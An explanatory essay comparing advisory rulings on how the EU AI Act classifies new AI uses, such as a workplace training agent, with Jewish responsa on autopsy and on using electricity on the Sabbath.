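# Advisory rulings on new uses of AI, compared with Jewish responsa

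## Questions that written rules do not settle

An advisory ruling is an authority's written answer on how existing rules apply to a situation someone has described, given outside any lawsuit or prosecution. Tax offices and financial regulators issue such rulings to companies that want an answer before they act. Rabbis have issued them on matters of Jewish law for more than a thousand years. The practice matters for AI because legislators write AI laws in general terms, partly for systems that do not exist yet, so developers often cannot tell whether a law covers a planned product.

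### Open texture

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the best-known account of why this happens. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share some features with cars and lack others, and the park keeper cannot tell from the word "vehicle" which features count. Hart says general words have an "open texture", meaning that they clearly apply to some cases and doubtfully to others. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting.

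Hart argues that more careful drafting would not cure the problem, for two connected reasons. Lawmakers do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. Hart's example is an electric toy car. The people who made the park rule chose quiet over cars and buses but never weighed it against a child's pleasure in a toy, so whoever rules on the toy car has to make a new decision. Lawmakers could fix the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, say as anything with wheels and a motor, but they would then be settling cases they had not considered, and would probably shut out motorised wheelchairs along with the cars.

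The American legal theorist Lon Fuller went further than Hart and argued that the wording of a rule can never decide a case by itself. Schauer (2008) recounts their 1958 exchange in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller's counterexample was a working army truck set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, yet one has to ask what the rule is for before applying it. The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone with a new AI product, because new products tend to fall at the edge of a rule's wording, where Hart and Fuller both expect doubt.

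### An AI agent that trains a company's own staff

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its duties to those classed as "high-risk". A system can be classed as high-risk through Annex III, which lists eight areas of use. The third is education and vocational training. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Suppose a haulage firm sets up an agent to teach its warehouse staff to use new equipment. The agent explains the equipment, sets quizzes, marks the answers and picks what each employee studies next. Is the agent high-risk?

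Point 3(b) matters most. It covers systems for evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer the learning of people "in educational and vocational training institutions at all levels". There are good reasons to think it covers the agent. The agent evaluates and steers, and teaching people to do their jobs is vocational training in the ordinary sense. The words about institutions can also be read as limiting only the part on steering, in which case the entry covers the marking of quizzes anywhere. But a haulage firm is not a training institution, and the Act deals with the workplace separately, in point 4. AI in education is regulated because it can decide the course of a person's education and working life, which a quiz on a pallet truck is unlikely to do.

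The European Commission leans towards yes in draft guidelines of May 2026. *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), by the AI-governance vendor Modulos, quotes passages that extend "institutions" to non-formal ones, such as adult and continuing education, and that treat systems matching employees with vocational training programmes as high-risk. A firm could still argue that an employer who teaches only its own staff is not an institution of any kind. The Act also exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not those that profile people. An agent that tracks each employee's progress to predict what the employee needs next is very likely profiling people.

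Small differences in the facts change the answer. If the agent only answers questions about the equipment and does not grade anyone, point 3(b) does not apply. If managers use the quiz results to decide promotions, the agent is probably high-risk as an employment system under point 4, whatever "vocational training" means. If the firm bought a general-purpose agent and turned it into a trainer itself, another question is who carries the duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a company counts as a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Providers have much heavier duties than users.

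If the answer is yes, then from 2 December 2027 the provider must run a continuous risk management process, keep technical documentation, meet standards of data governance and human oversight, and make the agent suitably accurate, robust and secure. The instructions for use must state how accurate it is. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy presupposes a clear standard of correctness, which many of the tasks people give to agents lack. A quiz mark can be right or wrong, but it is less obvious what an accurate coaching conversation would be. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, in *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), cites a 2021 estimate that compliance costs a 50-person firm between €216,000 and €319,000 for one product in the first year, though it warns that such costs are hard to estimate.

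If the answer is no, the Act requires little beyond making sure that employees know they are dealing with an AI system, though the firm may also adopt voluntary good practice. A firm that wrongly assumes the answer is yes may spend a six-figure sum on a quiz tool or drop the project. If it wrongly assumes the answer is no, it breaks the law, and its employees lose safeguards against a faulty system that judges their work.

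### How often the doubt arises

The fullest attempt to count such cases is *AI Act*, a March 2023 study by appliedAI, a German initiative for the use of AI in industry. The study predates the final Act, so it used the Commission's 2021 draft and the changes that the European Parliament and the Council had since proposed. With partner companies, appliedAI had turned the draft rules into four questions: whether something is an AI system at all, whether the regulation applies to it, whether it is prohibited, and whether it is high-risk. The study took 106 AI systems from a public library that appliedAI had built, covering ten corporate functions such as marketing, purchasing and human resources.

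appliedAI classed 19 systems as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. It could not place the other 42, nearly 40 percent. Depending on how those fell, the high-risk share would lie anywhere between 18 and 58 percent, where the Commission had expected 5 to 15.

One of the 42 raises almost the same question as the haulage firm's. Nine of the ten human-resources systems were high-risk. The tenth was IBM's "Your Learning", which recommends courses to IBM employees based on their skills and past results, and appliedAI could not tell whether the entry on education covered internal training. The version it used referred to training "institutions or programs". The final Act has only "institutions", which if anything supports the answer the firm wants, that internal training is not covered.

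Other doubts in the sample are less serious. appliedAI listed a cooking chatbot that suggests recipes and explains how to peel a pineapple as unclear, because the draft covered AI that allocates "tasks" according to personal characteristics. A regulator seems unlikely to pursue that case. After talks with the European institutions, appliedAI reported that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. It also conceded that thin descriptions caused some of the uncertainty, and that the sample does not represent AI use in general. The analysis also left out the exemption for narrow and preparatory work, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe notes in its *Risk Classification Database*. The 40 percent figure therefore suggests that the problem was common under the draft, but it is a poor guide to how common the problem is today.

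A newer count under the final Act is lower. For *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe used a language model and human reviewers to classify 628 German AI startups, and reached no conclusion on 69 of them, or 11 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later study gave each startup the class of its riskiest product. A startup with one clearly high-risk product was therefore classed as high-risk even if its other products were doubtful. Many of the 69 were unclear because facts were missing. For example, whether software that monitors batteries is high-risk can depend on where it is installed. An authority that takes questions can ask for such facts, while the researchers had only company websites to read.

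### Four responses to a gap

Legislators can rewrite the rule, which works well when the doubt is already known. Several of appliedAI's cases concerned software against cyberattacks, and the Council proposed adding that components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components, which would have settled those cases. But rewriting is slow and fixes only the gaps that someone has noticed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By the time it came into force more than three years later, companies were starting to build agents that its drafters had not had in mind. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it postponed the high-risk duties and left the substance of the classification rules largely unchanged.

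A second course is to wait for the courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with binding force, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. But no judge will consider what an institution is until someone deploys the training agent and an authority or an employee objects. Hart saw the same drawback in the law of negligence, where people may learn what reasonable care required only after they have failed to take it. The wait will be long for high-risk systems, because the duties covering them do not yet apply and so no one can breach them.

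In the meantime firms judge for themselves. The Act provides for this by letting a provider conclude that its own Annex III system is not high-risk. It is less clear who checks that conclusion. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of legal uncertainties and the bodies that could resolve them, but it lists no body for these self-assessments. Firms are also likely to err in both directions. appliedAI expected cautious companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that some developers on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, declared on their own authority that the Act did not apply to them. Most statements about compliance there concerned who was responsible for it, and few explained how anyone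 had achieved it.

The remaining option is to answer questions in advance. appliedAI recommended fast, binding answers to classification questions through one central European portal. The haulage firm would describe its agent and learn how it was classified before spending the money. The official who answered would make the choice that Hart says somebody has to make, but would make it about a real case and before anyone had broken a rule. Open texture would remain, because Hart's analysis applies to examples as much as to rules. The next firm, whose agent trains nurses, would still have to decide whether its case resembled the haulage firm's closely enough in the respects that matter.

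### Kinds of advisory ruling

Authorities give such answers in several forms, which differ mainly in whom they bind.

| Form | What the authority provides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation letter | An agency's reading of a rule as applied to the facts the asker describes | Usually no one; a court may give it weight |
| No-action letter | A statement that agency staff will not recommend enforcement, or that the agency does not intend it, if the facts are as described | Neither courts nor private claimants, and the agency usually keeps the right to change its mind |
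| Letter ruling | A tax authority's answer to one taxpayer about a described transaction | Generally the tax authority, towards that taxpayer only, provided the description was true and complete |
| Guidelines | A general statement, addressed to everyone, of how an authority reads a law | Usually no one |

The haulage firm would learn from an interpretation letter whether a company that trains its own staff is an "institution". A no-action letter could leave that question open and still let the firm go ahead, with the risk that an employee sues and a court disagrees. An answer modelled on a letter ruling would bind the regulator, but only for this agent as the firm described it. If the firm later used quiz results in promotion decisions, the protection would lapse. Guidelines would help every employer a little, but each would have to work out whether its own agent fits the examples.

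A legislature can strengthen any of these forms with reliance protection, a legal defence for someone who acted in good faith on an authority's answer. It can also decide whether an answer serves as precedent, an earlier decision that people consult in later cases. They must follow a binding precedent but need only consider a persuasive one. A regulatory sandbox is a related arrangement in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision and gets guidance, sometimes with relief from certain rules.

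Jewish law, or halakha, has relied on written answers for far longer than any modern agency. It covers ritual, family, commercial and civil matters, and many of its rules are set out systematically in codes such as the sixteenth-century Shulchan Aruch. Like statutes, the codes have gaps. For example, they do not mention electricity, which was unknown to their authors. A person with a question that the codes leave open can ask a posek, a scholar whose rulings others accept, and receive a written answer called a responsum (plural responsa). A responsum usually gives its sources and reasons, and later scholars consult it when a similar question comes up. No state enforces most responsa. They carry weight because the asker, the posek and later readers share an interpretive tradition, meaning the texts, methods of argument and training that let a community recognise a ruling as a sound reading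 of its law.

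## How a responsum is asked for, reasoned and later cited

"Responsum" is Latin for "answer". Roman jurists gave opinions to people who consulted them on points of law, and those opinions came to count as a written source of Roman law. From Augustus onwards, emperors licensed some jurists to answer with imperial authority. The rabbis who write responsa have mostly had no such licence. The Hebrew name for their genre, *she'elot u-teshuvot*, means "questions and answers".

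The practice grew because people lived far from the scholars they consulted. The Talmud, the record of rabbinic debate on which later halakha rests, mentions a litigant who said he could bring a letter from the Land of Israel to support his case. The Jewish Virtual Library treats that letter as an early responsum. A large literature began with the geonim, the heads of the Babylonian academies, who answered questions from Jews in distant countries. From the eleventh century, people increasingly turned to scholars in their own region. A later scholar, Ezekiel Landau of Prague (1713–1793), wrote a responsum on autopsy that can be traced from the original question to its use by rabbis a century later.

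### A death in London

A patient in London died after an operation for a gallstone, though the medical historian Edward Reichman has argued that it was more probably a bladder stone. Someone asked the city's Jewish scholars whether doctors were allowed to open the body to see what had gone wrong, so that they could operate on similar patients with less cutting and less danger. The community consulted Leib Fischels, a rabbi related to Landau by marriage, who wrote a treatise on the question and sent it to Landau. Jewish Miscellanies' *The Noda BiYehuda (Rabbi Yechekel Landau)* (2024) gives parts of Landau's reply in translation. Landau begins by restating the facts and the conflict between disgracing the corpse and gaining knowledge that might save lives.

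Nobody disputed the rules. Halakha forbids disgracing a corpse, and saving a life overrides nearly every prohibition, even when the danger is uncertain. Landau accepts that if the London case involved an uncertain danger to life, there would be nothing to discuss. He looks at cases where the principle plainly applies. People may dig through rubble on the Sabbath for someone who might be alive underneath. The Talmud discusses whether to open a murder victim's body, because a fatal defect found there could save the killer from execution. In both cases a particular person's life is at stake now, but no patient was waiting in London.

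Landau then applies the lenient view to other situations. If a possible future patient were enough, he writes, anyone could grind medicines or prepare a bloodletting knife on the Sabbath in case somebody fell ill that night, which no rabbi allowed. He also sees no workable line between a need that might arise tomorrow and one that might arise in ten years. And he fears that doctors who wanted to learn anatomy for the sake of future patients would have a reason to dissect every corpse.

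Landau rules that there is "no lenient approach whatsoever" and tells Fischels he was wrong to rush into a lenient answer. The ruling is narrower than it sounds, because it is based on there being no patient the autopsy could help. Garrel, in *An Autopsy in Antebellum America*, reads Landau as permitting an autopsy when it can immediately help someone who is gravely ill.

Landau also makes a weaker supporting point, that even non-Jewish doctors practise only on the bodies of executed criminals and of people who agreed to it while alive. Garrel connects this with the Murder Act of 1752, under which English anatomists received the bodies of executed murderers. But anatomists also bought bodies from grave robbers, which Landau either did not know or did not mention. His main argument does not depend on this point, but it shows that a rabbi who answers by letter knows about London hospitals only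 from his correspondents and his reading.

### Publication and later use

A responsum starts as a letter to one person, and publication is a separate decision. Landau published a first volume of responsa in 1776. The autopsy ruling is in the second, which came out in 1811, eighteen years after his death, with some responsa by his son Samuel.

Landau was not sure that he should publish all his rulings. In a passage that Torah in Motion, a Jewish educational organisation, reproduces in Hebrew, he describes a man who needed to shave during the middle days of a festival, when shaving is normally forbidden. Landau allowed it, but he hid his real reason from the man and presented the permission as an emergency measure. Twelve or fifteen years later, while sorting his papers for the printer, he decided to leave the ruling out. He then changed his mind because so many people were already shaving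 on those days that he thought it better for them to know of a permitted way. Even then he refused to reveal all his reasoning. Most responsa are more open than this, but the case shows that a published ruling does not always contain its author's reasons.

The autopsy responsum did give its reasons, and later rabbis developed them. Moses Sofer, the leading Hungarian authority of the next generation, agreed with Landau that the autopsy was forbidden and added another reason, that nobody may benefit from a dead body. He also said openly that Landau's reasoning would allow some other autopsies. If a patient with a similar disease were "before us", Sofer wrote in a passage quoted by Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli rabbinical college, an autopsy to cure that patient would almost certainly be permissible.

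Jacob Ettlinger, a German posek, rejected that step. He quoted Landau, then argued that one may not desecrate someone else's body to save a dying person, even a patient in the next room. Moses Schick, another Hungarian rabbi, wrote against him, and Ettlinger replied in print. According to Garrel, most rabbinic discussion of autopsy in the following century focused on Landau's conditions.

The argument then moved to what "before us" means. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a prominent twentieth-century Jerusalem posek, extended the permission to diseases so common that an autopsy would certainly help some patient straight away. Yeshivat Har Etzion also questions whether Landau was right to call the benefit unlikely when an autopsy is done to train doctors, since trainees will almost certainly meet patients. That objection is strong, but it does not answer Landau's comparison with preparing medicines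 on the Sabbath, since doctors will almost certainly need those medicines too.

*Autopsy* (1925), a responsum of the Reform movement's Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), finds no express ban on autopsy in the Bible, the Talmud or the Shulchan Aruch, and sees no basis in them for objecting unless the funeral would be unduly delayed. Landau had not pointed to an express ban either. He reached his answer by comparing cases, which will be less convincing to someone who expects a prohibition to be written down.

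### Authority without a court of appeal

People consulted Landau because they trusted his learning. Even David Tevele Schiff, London's chief rabbi, sent him questions, though Landau held no office above his and nobody in London was obliged to heed a rabbi in Prague. That trust lasted after his death. In 1862 a rabbinical student in Prague wrote home that everyone there still called Landau "Der Rebbe".

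Finegold (2025), in *Should You Pose Your Questions About Judaism to AI?*, attributes a sage's authority to the teachers he learned from and the skill he has shown in reasoning. Ordination helps, but many ordained rabbis send their hard questions to someone else. A posek's standing therefore grows slowly, as other scholars test his answers and come back with more questions.

Ancient Judaism had a supreme court, the Sanhedrin, which settled disputes by majority vote. Disagreements multiplied as it lost power in the first century. Menachem Elon, a historian of Jewish law who sat on Israel's Supreme Court, writes in the encyclopaedia article *Authority, Rabbinical* that each generation's scholars took its place. They have authority to decide the law for their own time, even if they are less wise than their predecessors. Elon illustrates the extent of this authority with a Talmudic story in which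 Rabbi Eliezer is outvoted on whether an oven is ritually pure. A voice from heaven declares him right, but Rabbi Joshua answers that the Torah "is not in Heaven", and the majority view stands.

The twelfth-century scholar Abraham ben David of Posquières, known as Rabad, held that a local rabbi must yield to the majority only after a formal vote, as Yeshivat Har Etzion explains. Such votes are rare without a Sanhedrin, so two towns can follow opposite rulings for generations.

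The Shulchan Aruch limits what a student may decide during his teacher's lifetime, in a passage translated in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate*. An answer is a decision, *hora'ah*, only if it concerns an actual case and tells the asker something new. A student may therefore say which side he favours in a theoretical dispute, or repeat a rule that everyone knows. One opinion in the code also lets him apply rulings from the books of earlier authorities, but forbids him to compare one case with another on his own. Landau had to make such a comparison, which is the part of the work that calls for a posek.

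### Asking a second sage

If nobody can appeal, a disappointed asker might try another rabbi. The Talmud restricts this (Avodah Zarah 7a). Someone whose sage has forbidden a thing may not ask another sage to permit it. If two sages are sitting together and disagree, the asker follows the one who is greater in wisdom and has more support, or otherwise the stricter view.

Medieval commentators gave different reasons for the restriction. Rashi thought that a contrary ruling would dishonour the first sage, according to The Jewish Press' *Don't Tread On Me* (2025). Nissim of Gerona, known as the Ran, added that it would look as though there were two Torahs. Rabad reasoned that people who bring a question to a rabbi submit to his jurisdiction, so his prohibition binds them like a vow (*Gray Matter III, Halachic Process, Appealing a Halachic Decision*). On Rabad's account, a neighbour with the same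 question should be free to ask elsewhere, because the neighbour has not submitted to the first rabbi. But the Ran's worry about two Torahs applies to the neighbour as well.

In practice the restriction is looser than it sounds. Greene (2025) explains in *Don't go shopping for the answer you want TB Avodah Zarah 7* that the Tosafists, medieval commentators from France and Germany, let the asker approach a second sage after telling him about the first ruling. Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century Polish authority, likewise objected only to keeping the first ruling secret, according to Talmudology. A parallel passage bars the second sage from permitting what a colleague has forbidden. Landau's answer to Fischels broke neither rule, because Fischels himself had sent the question on and Landau replaced a permission with a prohibition.

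### How far an earlier ruling binds

A later posek with a similar case has more freedom than the original asker. Most academic specialists hold that Jewish law has no doctrine of binding precedent, and Elon writes that such a doctrine conflicts with the law's basic approach to decisions. A judge must rule on "what he sees with his own eyes". He treats another scholar's responsum as an opinion, and how much weight it gets depends on its author's reputation and the quality of the argument.

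Washofsky, in *Taking Precedent Seriously*, thinks this describes the theory better than the practice. Past rulings shape what a community expects, enter the codes and become consensus. By then, Washofsky argues, they constrain a posek almost as tightly as binding precedent would. Elon's own history gives this some support, since he says the thousands of responsa by Meir of Rothenburg, a thirteenth-century German rabbi, bound the courts. The autopsy debate fits both accounts, because Ettlinger was free to reject the accepted reading of Landau but had to start from it.

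The law follows the later authorities, according to a maxim that Elon dates to the geonim. The maxim covers disputes from the middle of the fourth century onwards, and it can favour a pupil over his teacher or one later scholar over several earlier ones. This is surprising given the deep respect that rabbis have for earlier generations. Asher ben Jehiel, who led Jewish communities in Germany and then Spain around 1300, explained that later scholars know their predecessors' reasoning in addition to their own. The maxim therefore helps an innovator only if he has weighed the earlier view and can defend a different one to his contemporaries.

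Who counts as "later" is also in dispute. If the term includes living scholars, they may decide for themselves under the maxim, but if it means a recognised group of recent authorities, living scholars must follow that group. Washofsky believes Isserles meant the recognised group, but the historian Israel Ta-Shma read him as including living scholars.

A posek has to find earlier rulings before weighing them, and hundreds of thousands survive in almost a thousand known collections. The Responsa Project at Bar-Ilan University in Israel has put about 100,000 of them online, covering roughly a millennium, along with the Bible, the Talmuds, commentaries and codes. A rabbi can search for a term and follow a citation back to its source. This makes it easier to meet the condition attached to the maxim, so a rabbi who misses a relevant ruling has less excuse. The database does not rank results by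 authority, so a posek still needs training and judgement to do that.

### The dispute over codes

A code is meant to spare people this search. Rabbis were arguing about whether to rely on codes by the ninth century, when the Babylonian gaon Paltoi heard that most people preferred short digests to the difficult Talmud. He replied that digests were for scholars who had already studied the Talmud and needed to settle a doubt. Three centuries later the Spanish authority Joseph ibn Migash took nearly the opposite view. He wrote that nobody in his day knew the Talmud well enough to rule from it directly, so a judge who relied on a good digest was less likely to go wrong. Elon tells this history in *Codification of Law*.

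Maimonides, who admired Ibn Migash, began his code, the Mishneh Torah, in 1177 and worked on it for ten years. It has about 15,000 paragraphs and covers the whole of halakha, including laws that nobody could then practise. He wanted a reader to need only the Bible and this book, so for most rules he stated a single conclusion, without sources or dissenting opinions. He did not think he was repealing anything, and asked one critic, "Have I ordered all earlier books burned?" He conceded that he should have listed his sources in a separate work, but he never managed to write it.

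Rabad, his sharpest critic, feared that judges would stop studying the Talmud and lose the chance to choose between opinions. He went through the entire code and wrote short, often harsh notes referring readers back to the sources. A century later Asher ben Jehiel encountered a case in which a judge had relied on a rule in the Mishneh Torah but misunderstood it, as the Talmudic source made clear. Asher concluded that nobody should rule from the book without finding support in the Talmud. Hundreds of commentaries followed, and Elon observes that the code led to far more disagreement, though it was meant to end it.

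The critics' alternative also had drawbacks. In a civil claim, the person demanding money bears the burden of proof, and defendants learned to exploit this. They could cite any recognised authority who favoured their side and keep the money unless the claimant proved that authority wrong. As more opinions circulated, it became harder for courts to make defendants pay.

Joseph Karo, born in Spain in 1488 and later a judge in Safed, tried to meet both concerns by writing two books. The *Beit Yosef*, which took him twenty years, sets out the sources and the competing opinions. The *Shulchan Aruch*, first printed in 1565, gives only the conclusions. When three great earlier authorities had discussed a question, Karo followed the majority. He admitted it would be better to test every rule against the Talmud, but said the work would take too long.

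Two of Karo's three authorities had worked mainly in Spain, North Africa and Egypt, and Isserles thought Karo had neglected the scholars of Germany and Poland. Isserles also objected that counting votes among earlier authorities broke the maxim that the law follows later ones. He added glosses to the Shulchan Aruch with the rulings and customs of his region. His teacher, Shalom Shakhna, had refused to write a code for fear that later judges would feel bound by it. Judah Loew of Prague said that a judge who studied the sources and sometimes erred was better than one who followed a book blindly. His brother Hayyim denied that uniformity was desirable, because people differ in wisdom as they do in appearance.

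The lasting compromise was to put commentaries beside the text of the code. Joshua Falk, a pupil of Isserles, wrote one for the civil-law part, giving sources and rival views, and declared that nobody should rule from the code without it. Other scholars did the same for the remaining parts. Elon thinks the code would still have taken longer to gain acceptance without the massacres of 1648, which destroyed many centres of learning in eastern Europe and left survivors in need of a book they could rely on.

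Rabbis continued to write responsa even after a code was accepted, because a code sets out the law in the abstract, whereas a responsum decides a question about particular facts. Umbrellas became popular with men in Britain from about 1750, for example, and Landau had to decide whether one could be used on the Sabbath. He compared opening an umbrella to putting up a tent, which is forbidden, and most later authorities agree. Electricity later raised many more questions of this kind. The codes also depended on responsa for material. Jacob ben Asher, whose fourteenth-century code gave Karo his structure, drew on the responsa of his father, Asher ben Jehiel.

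### When communities could enforce rulings

For much of this history, a rabbi's ruling could be enforced. Many Jewish communities governed themselves with the local ruler's permission and ran their own courts. They could impose fines or a ban that cut the offender off from communal life, and some could imprison people. Asher ben Jehiel, answering a question from Burgos, wrote that Talmudic law allowed no arrest for debt, but noted that Spanish communities did jail members who failed to pay their share of the royal tax. Several communities in the East passed enactments requiring their judges to follow Maimonides. A book or responsum that was only persuasive in theory could thus become binding in a particular town.

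From the end of the eighteenth century, European states began granting Jews citizenship and gradually abolished their separate courts. Elon links these changes to the absence of any comprehensive new code with the standing of the Shulchan Aruch. Halakha lost much of its practical reach, and most later handbooks cover prayer, food, the Sabbath and family life but omit commercial law. Israel's rabbinical courts still have state-backed power over marriage and divorce. Elsewhere, compliance with halakha is now largely voluntary.

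In December 1855 Mark Blumenthal, house physician of the new Jews' Hospital in New York, asked its directors to let him perform an autopsy, because a colleague disputed his view of why a patient had died. They agreed, and word got around. The following month they appointed a committee to ask Nathan Adler, the chief rabbi in London, whether post-mortems should be allowed "under any circumstances", as The Occident, an American Jewish monthly, reported. Blumenthal's case was weak on Landau's test, since he wanted to settle an argument and no other patient was waiting for the result. The directors decided to consult Adler even though no court could have made them ask a rabbi or obey his answer.

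## Electricity on the Sabbath: a new technology decided case by case

Landau could rule on umbrellas by comparing them with tents, but rabbis who ruled on electric light, from the late nineteenth century onwards, found nothing so similar in the Talmud or its medieval commentaries. By 1991 rabbis had produced thousands of responsa, books and monographs on the use of electricity on the Sabbath and festivals, according to Broyde and Jachter (1991), two American Orthodox rabbis who surveyed the debate. Nearly all the authorities in their survey tell people not to use switches from Friday evening to Saturday night, but the authorities disagree about why.

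### Thirty-nine kinds of work

The Bible forbids work on the Sabbath but gives few examples, one of which is lighting a fire. The Mishnah, the early rabbinic collection of laws on which the Talmud comments, lists 39 kinds of work. They include sowing, baking, writing two letters, building, kindling a fire and striking the hammer blow that finishes an object. An act that isn't on the list can still count as a derivative of one that is. Watering plants, for example, is a derivative of sowing because it also makes plants grow.

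In *The Use of Electrical and Electronic Devices on Shabbat*, Nevins (2012) classifies an act done by a different mechanism as a derivative of a listed kind of work if its purpose and result match. The result must also last, so people may tie a shoelace on the Sabbath but not a permanent knot.

A ban counts as biblical if the rabbis thought it was part of the Bible's own prohibition, and as rabbinic if they added it themselves. Only danger to life overrides a biblical ban. Human dignity, a milder illness or sometimes a heavy financial loss can also override a rabbinic one. Two rabbis who both forbid an act may therefore disagree about when to allow exceptions, if one considers the ban biblical and the other rabbinic.

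Intention matters too. Someone may drag a chair across a dirt floor even though it might cut a furrow, which would count as ploughing, as long as they don't mean to cut one. But a man who cuts off a chicken's head to give to a child as a toy cannot plead that he never meant to kill the chicken, because its death was certain.

Some electrical appliances are easy to classify. An electric coffee grinder grinds, and grinding is on the list of labors forbidden on the Sabbath. A light switch is harder because it only closes a circuit, letting current flow until someone opens it again. Closing the circuit burns no fuel in the room and changes nothing permanently, but it produces light, which people used to get from fire.

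### Grounds for forbidding a switch

The most widely supported ground for prohibiting electricity on the Sabbath is kindling fire, at least for the incandescent bulb, in which current heats a metal filament until it glows. Maimonides wrote that someone who heats metal in order to temper it in water is guilty of a form of burning. Rabad replied that this was cooking or finishing an object. David Tzvi Hoffmann, a German posek, held that a glowing filament is fire even if there is no flame and nothing burns away, and his view became the consensus.

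Shlomo Goren, later chief rabbi of Israel, rejected this view in 1949. He argued that the metal in a bulb does not burn but takes in energy, gives it off and returns to its former state. He read Maimonides as referring only to a smith who heats metal and then plunges it into water to harden it. Auerbach, the Jerusalem posek, defended the majority view. His defence depended on reading Maimonides' words "in order to temper it" as a measure of temperature, meaning hot enough to temper. Goren's reading fits the words better. Auerbach also argued that if hot metal were not fire, even cooking on an electric element would break no biblical ban. Goren still held that rabbinic law banned switching lights on and off, so his argument made the act a less serious violation but did not permit it.

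Several early authorities thought that the current in the wires was a flame. Halakha lets people transfer an existing flame on a festival but not make a new one, so some concluded that people could switch on a lamp on a festival. Later rabbis generally rejected the argument because its physics was wrong.

Yitzhak Schmelkes, a nineteenth-century authority on Jewish law in Lemberg (now Lviv), proposed a reason for forbidding electricity that applies to every appliance. The Talmud forbids perfuming clothes on a festival because doing so creates something new, and Schmelkes argued that sending current into an appliance does the same, which would make it a rabbinic prohibition. Auerbach answered that the rabbis had banned only a few such creations and that nobody may extend the list. He also said that an act people do and undo all day creates nothing new. Nevins adds that Schmelkes's reasoning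 would also forbid pouring water into a glass.

Avrohom Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish after the title of his book, thought that closing a circuit was probably a form of building, because it joins separate parts into a working whole and brings the appliance "from death to life". The ban would then be biblical, and switching off would be demolition. Auerbach compared switching a circuit on and off to closing and opening a door, which is neither building nor demolition. He also pointed out that no leading authority before Karelitz had suggested that it was building, though this carries little weight in a system where the law follows later authorities. Most poskim sided with Auerbach, but many take Karelitz's view into account when they rule.

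Karelitz and others also argued that switching on an appliance completes it, like the last hammer blow. They cited a ban on winding a watch as precedent. Auerbach and the Swiss posek Yaakov Breisch replied that a finishing act must be permanent or take great effort, and that flipping a switch meets neither condition.

Other grounds for prohibiting electricity depended on side effects, such as sparks in the switch or warm wires. Solid-state electronics have made these grounds largely irrelevant. One author worried that switching something on would burn extra fuel at the power station, but Auerbach thought it likely that someone else would be switching something off at the same moment.

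### Auerbach and Nevins

After rejecting each ground for a ban, Auerbach concluded that nothing in the law forbids an appliance that neither heats nor glows, such as a fan. He still told people not to use one without great need. *Electricity in Jewish Law* (Yuter, 2013) translates his explanation that most people would not follow the distinction and would think they could turn on lights. Mordechai Halperin recounts on Sefaria that in 1967, when he was 21, Auerbach asked him how to answer people who wanted to use devices that Auerbach believed were permitted.

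Auerbach's other reason was tradition. He believed Schmelkes was wrong, but observant Jews had long treated electricity as forbidden and nearly all rabbis had approved, so he thought they should continue to do so.

Rabbis can still rely on a theoretical permission in an urgent case. Members of a kibbutz once asked Rabbi Shmuel David whether they could telephone a vet on the Sabbath, because a disease was about to kill nearly all the chickens they depended on for income. David allowed the call if they used the telephone in an unusual way. He reasoned that Auerbach was probably right, and that even if Schmelkes was right, the ban was only rabbinic and could be set aside because of the animals' suffering and the great need. On Karelitz's view, the call would have broken a biblical ban, and these reasons would not have been enough to allow it. Peninei Halakha's *Electricity and Electrical Appliances*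 turns this kind of reasoning into a general rule. It says that people should treat electricity as biblically forbidden in ordinary circumstances, but that in times of need, when there are further reasons for leniency, they may rely on the view that the ban is rabbinic.

Nevins wrote for the Conservative movement, which treats halakha as binding but is more willing than Orthodoxy to revise earlier rulings. Its law committee approved his responsum in May 2012 by 17 to 2, with two abstentions. He accepts most of Auerbach's objections and also rejects the argument from fire, so he finds no general ban on closing a circuit. He therefore permits lights, fans and lifts, but not cooking with an electric element or a microwave oven, because it has the same purpose and result as cooking over a fire.

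He is much stricter about devices that store data. Saving a file leaves a lasting record, as ink on parchment does, so he counts it as a derivative of writing, and therefore considers using a computer, camera or smartphone a biblical violation. The older debate about telephones was about circuits and noise, but a smartphone also logs every call.

Nevins then applies a second test, whether a device disturbs the rest the Sabbath requires. He discourages radios and music players on this ground, even where they involve no forbidden work. Because such bans are rabbinic, human dignity can override them. A person who cannot read print may therefore use an e-reader with its network functions switched off.

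Like Auerbach, Nevins respects existing custom, and he says a community that already avoids all appliances should continue to do so. But he lets people in other communities turn on the lights, whereas Auerbach asked everyone to follow the custom except in great need.

### A lamp, an LED and a motion sensor

An LED produces light in a semiconductor, without a glowing filament. The table shows how the four main grounds apply to an incandescent lamp, an LED, and an LED that a sensor switches on when someone walks past and gains nothing from the light.

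| Ground | Incandescent lamp | LED | LED on a motion sensor, no benefit to the walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindling fire | Biblical ban | No ban, on most views | No ban, on most views |
| Building | Biblical ban | Biblical ban | Rabbinic ban for most authorities, none for some |
| Completing an object | Biblical ban | Biblical ban | Rabbinic ban for most authorities, none for some |
| Creating something new | Rabbinic ban | Rabbinic ban | Disputed; some authorities permit it |

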